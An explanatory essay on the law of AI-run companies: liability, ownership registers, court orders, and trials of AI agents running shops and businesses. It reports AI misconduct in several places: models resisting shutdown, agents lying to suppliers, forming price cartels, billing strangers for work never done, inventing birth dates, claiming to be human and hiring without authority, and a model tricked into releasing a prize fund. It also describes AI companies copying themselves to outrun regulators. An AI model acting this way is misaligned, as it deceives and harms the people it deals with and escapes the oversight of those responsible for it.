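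To deter harm, the law has to punish the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave. If both twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to punish them together. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair, and counting the copies doesn't reveal which.

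The A-corp deals with both problems through a public register and digital keys. Its human owners would have to disclose their names, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the register recorded it. The owners would give a master key to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100, and could withdraw them. A bank would check each permission against the register before acting on it. Anything done with a valid key would count as the company's act, even if the AI that used the key had pursued its own purpose.

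Under this system, Maya could have looked up the escrow company before paying and traced it to a human owner, and Ana could not have left the company without one. But the owner would normally keep limited liability. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that personal liability would not deter harm an owner had no practical way to prevent. Owners could still lose whatever they had invested, and courts could pierce the corporate veil to hold them personally liable. The proposal leaves open a switch to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

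Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, a dishonest agent could present false credentials, and some customers would rather not know whom they are paying. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents to register before taking significant actions and require businesses to check them, much as banks must identify their customers. LoPucki saw the same dangers but argued instead for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mostly for crime.

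### Would these companies organise themselves?

Registration alone cannot show whether the many AIs inside a company share any goals. Arbel and colleagues claim that this problem would resolve itself. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager with the master key would therefore share control only with AIs that had similar goals, and give all others narrow permissions. If a manager chose badly, its company would run out of money and close. The surviving companies would each act like a single agent and take care to avoid costly lawsuits.

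The first half of this argument is plausible for a company meant to last. An AI told to keep a warehouse stocked for ten years would have good reason to guard the company's bank account, but one told to finish a job by Friday would have much less reason to avoid a court judgment next year. Because a court can take only the money a company still has, Maya's fraudster could spend the $100,000 on computing to carry out its instructions and leave little to collect.

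The human owner can also take that money out of the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners might instead let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Some owners might do this, but an AI that expected to lose the money would have less reason to protect it.

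Competition removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. If the authorities caught only half of all frauds like the one on Maya, a $150,000 fine would cost companies an average of $75,000 per fraud, while each fraud earns $100,000. Companies that cheated would grow faster than honest ones, even if every company could pay its fines. When competition does remove a harmful company, that company fails, and its customers and other creditors bear part of the losses.

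If a thousand A-corps used copies of one model, and the copies cared only that some copy succeeded, taking one company's money would not deter the rest. There is a little evidence that having copies can affect a model's behaviour. In 2025 tests that Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research found that models which already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt said the computer hosted their only copy. Registration fees would discourage people from creating needless companies, as the proposal points out, but wouldn't stop different owners from choosing the same model.

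In an online simulation built by Arbel and colleagues, language models respond to changes in legal penalties. This supports the claim that penalties can influence an AI, but does not test whether many AIs would form a coherent company. Their main evidence for coherence is an analogy with human firms, which also promote trusted people and restrict everyone else. But a human firm can sue a manager who steals from it, and the state can imprison the manager. An A-corp would have no such remedy against an AI that misused its key. This might make AI managers careful, or it might make them refuse to share control. The claim that AIs would form a coherent company seems most believable for well-funded companies with long-term goals, and least believable for the cheap, short-lived ones that a fraudster would prefer.

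### Many companies, one defect

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank also starts from cheap companies in a November 2026 paper on AI personhood, which Legal Theory Blog covers in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). According to the abstract, AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them and give each very little money. Rules that set a minimum amount of capital for each company would then be ineffective.

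Suppose an owner has $5 million of capital and 100 AI-run repair businesses, one of which causes a fire that does $1 million of damage. If a single company holds all the businesses and the capital, it can pay for the damage in full. If the owner instead splits the capital equally among 100 companies, one for each business, the victim can collect only $50,000.

A court could solve this problem by treating the 100 companies as one, so that their pooled $5 million could pay for accidents that happen separately. But Zucca identifies a second problem. Many companies may run on the same model, and a defect in it could cause a $1 million fire at all 100 businesses at once. The damage would total $100 million, and the pooled $5 million would cover only 5 percent of it.

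The model's developer is best able to prevent such a defect, but under current rules it would pay only a small fraction of the damage. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the right to their repayments. Like the lender, the developer passes the risk to others. Victims are like the investors, except that they never agreed to take the risk and could not charge for it. Regulators typically make the seller of a securitisation keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, or about $95 million in the repair example. The developer would need to bear the full harm if nobody could observe its safety work.

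Stricter capital rules might not help much with rare disasters. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive with 99.5 percent probability. Suppose the defect has a 0.4 percent chance of causing the fires in any year, and no other large risk threatens the companies. They could meet such a standard without holding any capital against the fires, because it allows a 0.5 percent chance of failure. A repair that cut the chance of fires to 0.1 percent would prevent an average of $300,000 of damage a year. But the companies can lose only their $5 million, so the repair would save them an average of $15,000 a year. If it cost $50,000 a year, they would have no financial reason to pay for it.

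Zucca therefore proposes combining the liability of companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold capital to pay claims. Common control is fairly easy to establish when one human owns all the companies. But if 100 companies had no members and followed copies of one model, a court would have to decide whether the copies were one controller or 100. This is the thick identity problem again, which the A-corp would solve only if the companies' legal boundaries matched the goals of the AIs running them.

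### Who should pay

Legislators have four main ways to make more money available to pay for harm done by an AI-run company. They differ in whom they motivate to prevent harm and in whether they still work when the company has no human owner.

| Remedy | Who gains a reason to prevent harm | Does it work without a human owner? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Whoever runs the company, up to the amount it holds | Yes, if somebody checks that the money is still there | Owners can divide a business among many companies |
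| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which can demand safeguards or refuse cover | Yes, while the company keeps paying for cover | One defect can produce claims on many policies at once |
| Owner liability | The owner | No | The owner may be another company with little money |
| Developer liability | The developer, for every company that uses its model | Yes | The victim may be unable to prove a defect |

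A minimum capital requirement is the easiest safeguard to put into a statute, and Delaware's draft AIC bill includes one. In Maya's case, a $50,000 minimum would have raised what each buyer could collect from $400 to $1,000, if the agent had not spent the reserve too. Somebody would have to check the account regularly, and a company with no members has nobody inside it to do that.

Insurance could supply that supervisor. An insurer that might have to refund fifty buyers would want to inspect the company's records before renewing its policy. But insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate fraud, so a policy would help Maya only if it had to pay customers regardless of the agent's intent. Insurers wrote existing policies for directors and officers with human decision-makers in mind. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a commentary on such insurance, describes Delaware's proposed company as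 arguably "an entirely new challenge" for the industry.

Making owners pay is easier to justify here than in a large public corporation, whose thousands of shareholders could not realistically supervise it. The sole owner of an AI-run company chose the AI and can usually replace it. Arbel and colleagues are right that liability cannot make an owner prevent harm that is unpreventable, but it can still affect how much money she lets the AI handle, or whether she starts the business.

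Of the four, only developer liability is aimed directly at the party that can correct a defect in every company at once. It fits Maya's case less well. If the agent cheated because Ana told it to increase income, the developer might fairly object to paying for her instruction. If Ana had downloaded and retrained the model, AB 316 would allow the developer to blame her changes. For a single company whose founder has gone, compulsory insurance would probably help the victim most, since the insurer could still pay after everyone else had left. Insurance would be much less reliable if thousands of companies used a defective model, because the claims could bankrupt the insurer too. The developer's capital would then matter more.

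## Who can identify and stop an AI-run company?

Lawsuits, insurance and capital rules all depend on someone being able to find the company and stop it. Suppose five families complain that Ana's rental LLC has taken a deposit from each of them for the same house. An investigator wants to know who is behind the LLC and how to stop it from taking a sixth deposit. The state that registered the LLC, its bank and the tax authority each collect different facts about it, but none routinely asks whether software makes the company's decisions.

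### What the company's records would show

The LLC's certificate of formation gives the company's name and its registered agent, the person or firm in Delaware that accepts legal papers for it. The certificate doesn't have to name any member, so it would look the same in all three arrangements. LoPucki complains that most American states "sell anonymous entities" in this way.

The registered agent should know a little more, because a Delaware LLC must give its agent the name, address and telephone number of a human who can receive messages. But that human can be an employee or other representative rather than a member, so in Arrangements B and C the investigator might reach someone whose only job is to forward messages.

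American banks must generally identify every human who owns at least 25 percent of a company customer, and one human who has significant responsibility for running it. In Arrangement A, Ana is both. If the house company in Arrangement B applied for a new account, the bank would trace its ownership to the repair company, and then back to the house company. In Arrangement C, the bank would find no owner. Neither company could truthfully name a human who runs it, so a careful bank would refuse the account. But Ana probably opened the account before she left, and the bank's file may still name her years later.

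The tax authority has a similar problem. A company that wants a federal tax number must name a human "responsible party" who controls its money and property, and must report any change within 60 days. After Ana leaves, the company has nobody new to report. The first sign of a change might be that the rent disappears from her own tax return, because a person who is the only member of an LLC normally reports its profits there.

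An investigator can use these records more easily to find a founder than to show that she has left. Finding Ana would still help, because she could explain how she set up the software and who supplies it.

### The American register and the rules abroad

Congress tried to end anonymous company ownership with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), from January 2024 the rules required tens of millions of companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, who owned or controlled them. An interim rule exempted domestic companies in March 2025, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

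Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their owners, but only the non-American ones. So the federal register might identify the human behind a Marshall Islands company that registered in Ohio, but it would contain nothing about Ana's Delaware LLC.

The old rules might not have revealed anyone in Arrangements B and C either. They covered humans who owned at least 25 percent of a company or had substantial control over it. A company with no such human would have had to leave that part of the form blank or enter a false name. But a blank entry would have been a useful warning, and a false name would have given prosecutors an offence to investigate.

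The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make sure their authorities can identify a company's beneficial owners, through a register or an equally effective alternative. FATF cannot pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which can make banks reluctant to deal with those countries. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) notes that FATF lets a bank rely on somebody else's identity checks only if the bank remains responsible for them.

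European Union countries keep central registers of beneficial owners, and a regulation that applies from July 2027 will make the rules more uniform. Under the regulation, a beneficial owner is generally a human who holds at least 25 percent of a company or controls it by other means. A company that can find no such person must report this and name its senior managers instead. This works for a company with scattered shareholders and a human chief executive, but a company run by software, with no human owner, would have nobody to name.

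Access to the registers has also narrowed. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened them to the general public, and under newer rules journalists and others can use them if they show a legitimate interest. Medina (2026), in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*, reports that the reforms governments promised after that leak of offshore financial records have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

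The table shows what an investigator would find. The last row shows what they would find if Ana had formed her companies in an EU country that allowed each arrangement.

| Check | What the company must supply | A: Ana is the member | B: two companies own each other | C: no member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware certificate | Its name and registered agent | No owner's name | No owner's name | No owner's name |
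| Registered agent | A human contact | Ana, or someone she chose | A contact who may control nothing | A contact who may control nothing |
| Bank | Its large owners and one human who runs it | Ana | Nobody, or Ana from an old file | Nobody, or Ana from an old file |
| Tax authority | A human responsible for its money | Ana | Probably Ana's old details | Probably Ana's old details |
| American federal register | Nothing, if it is domestic | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
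| EU register | Its human owners or controllers, or else its senior managers | Ana | No human to name | No human to name |

### Which orders need a human to obey them

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing something. In Arrangement A, a court could order the LLC to stop taking deposits, and Ana would risk a fine or prison if she knowingly let it continue. In B and C, the software might read the order and comply, but if it didn't, the court would have nobody inside the company to punish. Blycha and colleagues point out that the law ordinarily disciplines a company by imposing consequences on the humans who control it.

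A federal injunction also binds outsiders who know about it and actively help the company disobey. A cloud host that kept running the software after reading the order might be bound in this way. So a court may be able to stop the deposits by notifying the host, even if nobody at the company reads the order.

An asset freeze works through the bank and needs no cooperation from the company. It would keep the deposits in the account until the case ended, which would make fraud much less profitable. But the Supreme Court decided in 1999 that federal courts generally may not freeze a defendant's money just because someone suing for breach of contract fears it will disappear. The families would probably need a state procedure or a regulator's help. If the company held cryptocurrency and only the software had the keys, there would be no bank to carry out the freeze.

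Receivership is the most useful of these powers when a company has no humans, because the court appoints a human receiver to take charge of the company's property. From then on, the receiver's decision about the house would stand. A bank or host will normally hand over an account when it sees the court's order. A program that alone holds its keys is harder to deal with, but a receiver who controls the server can at least switch it off.

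Dissolution, which Alexander and Simon regard as an off-switch for AI-run companies, also doesn't require the company's agreement. A court dissolving Ana's company would probably appoint a receiver as well, because somebody would still have to sell the house and repay the families.

A state can also refuse to register a company from elsewhere, but this has limited effect. Selling to residents over the internet often doesn't count as doing business in the state, so the company may not need to register. A company that should have registered but didn't typically owes fines and cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers, but its contracts stay valid. The Constitution also limits how far a state can shut out interstate trade. Refusal would inconvenience Ana's rental company if it had to evict a tenant, but might make no difference to an online escrow service that never sued anyone.

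Only the injunction depends on a human at the company who fears the consequences of disobeying. The other powers depend on people elsewhere, mostly at banks and hosting companies, who must be within the court's reach.

### Why LoPucki expected crime, and no ban

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that no human controls, and expects such entities to be most successful in crime. An honest landlord could save some work by handing everything to software, but a criminal gang would gain more because software has no body for the police to capture and doesn't fear punishment. A company would also give the software a name under which to rent offices and hire people without revealing that they were dealing with software.

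The second part of the argument is that states would not keep such entities out, because American states compete for the fees they earn by registering companies, and founders can choose any state. The law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" in 1993, because it pushes states to offer laws that investors like. LoPucki thinks it pushes them towards "no meaningful regulation at all", because companies choose their own regulator and prefer not to be regulated.

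If Delaware refused to register AI-run companies but Nevada accepted them, the companies could still do business in Delaware because of the internal affairs doctrine. An existing Delaware company could also move its registration to Nevada. Delaware would lose the registration fees, which would come to $300,000 a year if 1,000 founders would each have paid $300.

Defenders of competition between states for company registrations reply that it affects only a company's owners and managers, who chose the state. LoPucki answers that company law also determines who can be inside a company and what the government can find out about it. These rules affect outsiders too, such as the five families, who had no part in choosing Delaware.

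Events since 2018 support parts of LoPucki's argument. Delaware's officials have promoted the AIC partly as a source of revenue, and Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes a national government offering its own category of company. LoPucki also argued that American governments could not tell who controlled the companies they chartered. The federal register had begun to change that, but the exemption for domestic companies ended the effort.

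Other events count against the prediction. Wyoming wanted DAOs to register there and still decided that a DAO must dissolve if no human controls it. The Bahamas, also competing for this business, requires a responsible person. Delaware's draft would regulate an AIC more heavily than an ordinary LLC. So competition has not pushed every new form towards having no rules. But these rules cover only the new forms, and a founder who dislikes them can use an ordinary LLC, roughly as LoPucki would expect.

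The state laws against AI personhood do not necessarily show that states would stop AI-run companies. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) presents the Idaho and Utah statutes as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and conscious machines. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* similarly reads their legislative history as a fear that more kinds of person would dilute the rights of humans. A legislature with that fear could still allow software to run companies and collect fees from them.

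The prediction about crime has a different weakness. A criminal who left a company with no members would normally give up the legal power to direct its money, and would have to trust the software to pay. Ordinary shell companies already let owners hide while keeping that power. Arrangement A with a concealed owner therefore seems more attractive for most crime than Arrangement C. Arrangement C would suit someone who wanted to cause harm and didn't need the proceeds, or software pursuing its own aims.

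Bayern is more optimistic, because he expects outside regulators and courts to deal with any harm the company causes. A safety rule for rented houses, for instance, applies to Ana's LLC whether she or a program chooses the tenants. If the LLC breaks the rule, the state can sue it by name and seize its house, which would not be possible if the software traded without a company.

Bayern and LoPucki seem to have different kinds of business in mind. The vending machines in Bayern's first article stay where they are, and a sheriff can seize them. LoPucki worries about an online business that can move its money, its computers and its registration. Outside regulation works fairly well for the first kind but is much less reliable for the second.

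### Machine corporations and their copies

*The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, revives LoPucki's warning for much more capable AI. It argues that today's AI systems lack the kind of consciousness that would entitle them to human rights, then considers the legal personality that companies have, which requires no consciousness. This kind of personality is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 described how a monastery could hold rights without having a soul.

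One fear is that an AI could get most of what personhood offers by running a company, which would then be called a machine corporation, or M-corp. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and that an AI in charge of one would inherit them all. For example, American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI running one could too. He expects AI systems to use whatever rights they get to argue for more.

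Saying that an AI inherits the rights of a company it runs is probably too strong. The rights would belong to the company, and some of them may depend on the humans in it. A court that bases corporate speech rights on the people in a company could refuse them to a company that has none. The argument is stronger for a company whose human owner leaves every decision to software. A court would have no obvious reason to deny that company the right to donate to a political candidate chosen by the software.

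Hoel and Aguirre's more original concern is copying, although *Human Indignity* (2018) had already warned that one company can create another to take the blame and then cease to exist. Markovic describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, whose law permits DAOs, and trade in America and Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group can fight in court, move assets to related companies and form new ones. Each company is a separate legal person with its own right to a hearing, so regulators might fall behind even if they won every case.

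They also expect trouble with evidence. Evidence of an M-corp's intentions would have to come from its AI's reasoning records, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that humans find harder to read, which would make those records even less useful.

Copying a company is slower than copying software, though. Each new company needs a registration and an agent, and usually a bank account. The Marshall Islands also requires every DAO to identify a beneficial owner each year, so creating thousands of them would require either thousands of false reports or the same name on thousands of reports. Either would give an investigator a lead. These obstacles help only if officials compare the reports, and they matter little to a group that holds cryptocurrency and never applies for a bank account.

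The companies might also depend on the same suppliers. If 1,000 companies rent one model from one developer, a regulator who persuades that developer to withdraw it can stop them all at once. The companies are hardest to stop when they run their own copies of the model on hosts in countries that ignore one another's court orders.

### Requiring a human with real control

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre's main proposal is that no company should be formed or do business in a country unless the authorities can identify a human who really controls it and answers for its actions. This would forbid Arrangements B and C, as well as some versions of A, such as one in which Ana has signed away her power to overrule the software.

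The rule would need a definition of real control, which Wyoming's statute lacks. One possible definition, based on the test for residual control, would require that the named human be able to refuse the software's choice when something unexpected happens, and that the refusal take effect. A regulator could check this by asking Ana to suspend the program for an hour and seeing whether she can. The check would show whether she has the necessary access, such as passwords, but not whether she understands the business well enough to know when to refuse.

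The proposals also include a national register that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, linked to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Updated FATF standards might then cut M-corps off from banks.

The families could have used the register to find out whom to complain to. But AI agents are harder to count than cars. If Ana's program starts twelve copies of itself to answer tenants and closes them an hour later, the register needs a rule on whether to count one agent or thirteen. It would be simpler to give a single number to everything that acts under one company's authority, which is close to the company register that Arbel and colleagues propose.

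Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not solved two problems, one of which is how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere. The internal affairs doctrine, which leaves a company's internal governance to its home state, is a weak reason not to act. Ohio could require anyone trading there to name a responsible human, and frame this as a condition of trading. Enforcing the rule against a company with no staff or property in Ohio would be harder.

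The other problem is how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Suppose an M-corp offers someone $20,000 a year to sign its forms. If the job carries a 10 percent yearly chance of a $500,000 judgment, it costs $50,000 a year on average, and a person with savings should refuse. Someone with almost no assets might accept, since a court could take little from them. The threat of prison would deter more of these people, but it seems unfair to imprison someone for a decision they couldn't have prevented because they never had control.

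Kurz proposes digital identity checks as a partial remedy. A company could never have a higher identity rating than the accountable humans behind it, and the rating would also depend on whether they had validly delegated their authority. The checks would become stricter as the stakes rose. Ana's company might answer enquiries with only a contact address on file, but need her verified identity before it took a deposit. This would burden small businesses less than requiring every check at the start. The checks would catch invented people more reliably than paid figureheads, because a figurehead with a genuine passport and a signed contract could earn a high rating and still be unable to stop the software.

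### The case against AI personhood and the replies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, opposes any legal personhood for AI. Mark Brakel (2026) makes its case in *Should AIs be people too?*. He argues that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, and let the entity fail when things went wrong. He adds that nobody knows whether taking an AI's money or threatening to switch it off works like a fine or a prison sentence. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

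Brakel's first objection applies to any subsidiary with little money, including one with a human manager. He also says that people can trace every decision a corporation makes, unlike an AI's, to an identifiable human director. Anonymous companies show that he overstates how traceable corporate decisions are. A ban on AI personhood would not affect Ana's LLC, so Hoel and Aguirre's rule about human control addresses the problem more directly.

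Defenders of AI-run companies have several replies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that strict rules would send the business offshore. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* predicts that AI managers will create more value, at least outside corporations. Brensing thinks institutions built on cooperation between humans and AI will last longer than ones built on control.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, they and humans could trade repeatedly in small amounts, and each side would have something to lose from a conflict. Suppose an AI could gain 100 by seizing resources once, or 10 a year by trading for them. If it expects to trade for twenty years, trading is worth 200, so it should keep trading. If it expects humans to replace it in five years, trading is worth only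 50, less than seizing the resources. The argument therefore depends on the AI caring about the future and believing that humans will respect its rights. It also fails if the AI becomes strong enough to take everything and no longer needs anyone to trade with.

This reply doesn't require companies without humans. Salib and Goldstein also co-wrote the A-corp proposal, which would put every company's human owner on a public register. The investigator could find Ana under either that proposal or Hoel and Aguirre's. Hoel and Aguirre would also require her to have real control over the company when the investigator calls. The A-corp proposal would let her own it while the AI runs it.

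## Could AI systems build up wealth through companies?

Control over an AI-run company matters more if the company becomes rich. In the best-known public trials up to December 2026, developers gave AI agents real money and told them to make a profit, and most of the agents lost some of it. Agents did much better in simulations, where the top model turned $500 into more than $15,000 in a simulated year.

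### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes how it was set up by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs. They signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They then gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. The rent totals $270,000 over the lease, so unless the shop does well, someone other than Luna will have to pay most of it.

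The shop Andon Market is a version of Arrangement A, described earlier. The founders signed the lease, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and quotes "Luna, Owner", but this is marketing.

By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. Luna had ordered too many candles and had trouble scheduling staff. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson called Luna a "decent manager", but he sometimes ignored its requests because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

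In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. The SFGate reporter complained that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. If the humans nearly always approve, Luna has a good deal of real authority over the shop, but Andon Labs can still refuse.

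### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives a fuller record of people overruling an AI manager. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

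For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a new procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

It gives less credit to Seymour Cash, a second AI agent appointed as chief executive. Cash cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This is some evidence against relying on one AI to supervise another, at least when the two are near copies.

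Claudius and Cash also agreed to sell an employee onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. No rule covered this, and the humans running the project took control back and gave it to Cash. There was little doubt that the humans' decision would stand, since Claudius also had no access to payments and needed a human for every purchase.

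Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar system in their newsroom and gave it less help. Futurism reports that the system started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### Businesses that AI agents started themselves

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models thought up their own businesses and sold to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026. Every business had $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card and a website, but all 15 lost money.

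| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little. Fable found real customers for funeral programmes and building permit reports but spent too much on advertising. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true results were worse. Most human founders would not have made a profit within three days either.

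The trial was supposed to run without human help, but Astra asked for help 21 times and would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Even an AI agent that is good at selling still encounters forms it cannot answer truthfully. Some sign-up forms in the trial asked for a date of birth. Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused because that would be "a false statement about identity".

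A rougher trial in September went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, having spent about $360 on transactions and about $2,800 on computing. One model, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did, and another had sent so much spam that a recipient complained in public. The staff voided the invoices and disabled the email accounts.

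### A year of selling snacks in a simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removes most of these practical obstacles by simulating the world. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. If it misses that fee for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

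In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428. A run cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so after fees Astra would leave its owner about $380 better off than Sol would. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's score. The best Western scores have been rising by about $820 a month. At that pace they would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, though a linear projection is a poor guide to how AI improves.

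A newer model does not always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in the vending-machine test in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It remembered reading the paper about the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers were traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. A model that knows it is in a simulation may behave better or worse with real money, so its profits and conduct in the test are not very good evidence of how it would run a real business.

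The models often used dishonest or anticompetitive tactics. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't been charged for. In a version of the test where models compete, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, though Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes that model's plan to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies. A real company that grew rich this way would also face lawsuits, so its bank balance would overstate its wealth.

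### Who holds the keys to an AI's cryptocurrency

A program can hold cryptocurrency without a bank or a company. Whoever has the private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the coins. In the best-known cases, humans either held the key or bypassed the AI.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey built and let post on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year the chatbot promoted a joke cryptocurrency that strangers had created. Admirers sent it coins, and its holdings passed $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet, although news reports called the chatbot an AI millionaire.

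Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, gave a model control over a prize fund. Its developers instructed the model never to release the money, and players paid to send it messages. After 481 failed attempts, one player got the model to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and collected about $47,000. In March 2025 a thief broke into the dashboard that operators used to run the trading agent AIXBT, queued instructions and took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000.

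Ayrey could have spent Truth Terminal's money at any time. Freysa had something closer to control of its fund, but transferred the money to the first person who told it a convincing enough story.

### What a company adds

A crypto wallet lets software hold only coins. Software could also act through a company to own houses or patents, employ people who would hesitate to work for an anonymous wallet, and sue a supplier that cheated it. An AI agent with only a wallet can do little about a theft unless a human or a company brings the claim.

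A company can also borrow, because it has property to offer as security. Suppose Ana's company has $1 million, borrows another $1 million at 4 percent and buys $2 million of houses that return 7 percent a year. The houses earn $140,000 and the interest costs $40,000, so the company makes 10 percent on its own money. But if the houses lose half their value, they are worth only enough to repay the loan.

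A company also has no natural lifespan. Human fortunes tend to break up because owners spend money during their lives and heirs divide what is left. In Arrangement C, nobody inherits the company or expects a dividend, so it could reinvest everything it earned. In Arrangement A, the company may grow just as fast, but Ana owns the wealth.

### A million dollars left alone for fifty years

If a company leaves $1 million untouched for 50 years at 5 percent a year, it ends up with

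$1,000,000 × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $11.5 million.

At 10 percent it ends up with about $117 million. Doubling the rate multiplies the result by ten because each year's return earns returns in later years.

An AI would not need business skill to do this, because it could buy a fund that tracks the stock market and hold it. But the calculation leaves out most of what would affect the money over half a century, including tax and inflation. The table shows what remains, in millions, if the company pays tax each year at 21 percent, the US federal corporate rate, and if prices also rise by 3 percent a year.

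| | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No tax or inflation | $11.5m | $117.4m |
| After tax on each year's return | $6.9m | $44.8m |
| After tax, in today's prices | $1.6m | $10.2m |

If the company spent $50,000 a year on its server, software and registered agent, it would use up the entire 5 percent return on $1 million, and the fund would never grow. Investors also rarely earn 10 percent for long on money they cannot afford to lose. If many AI-run companies bought the same promising assets, they would bid up prices, which would reduce returns.

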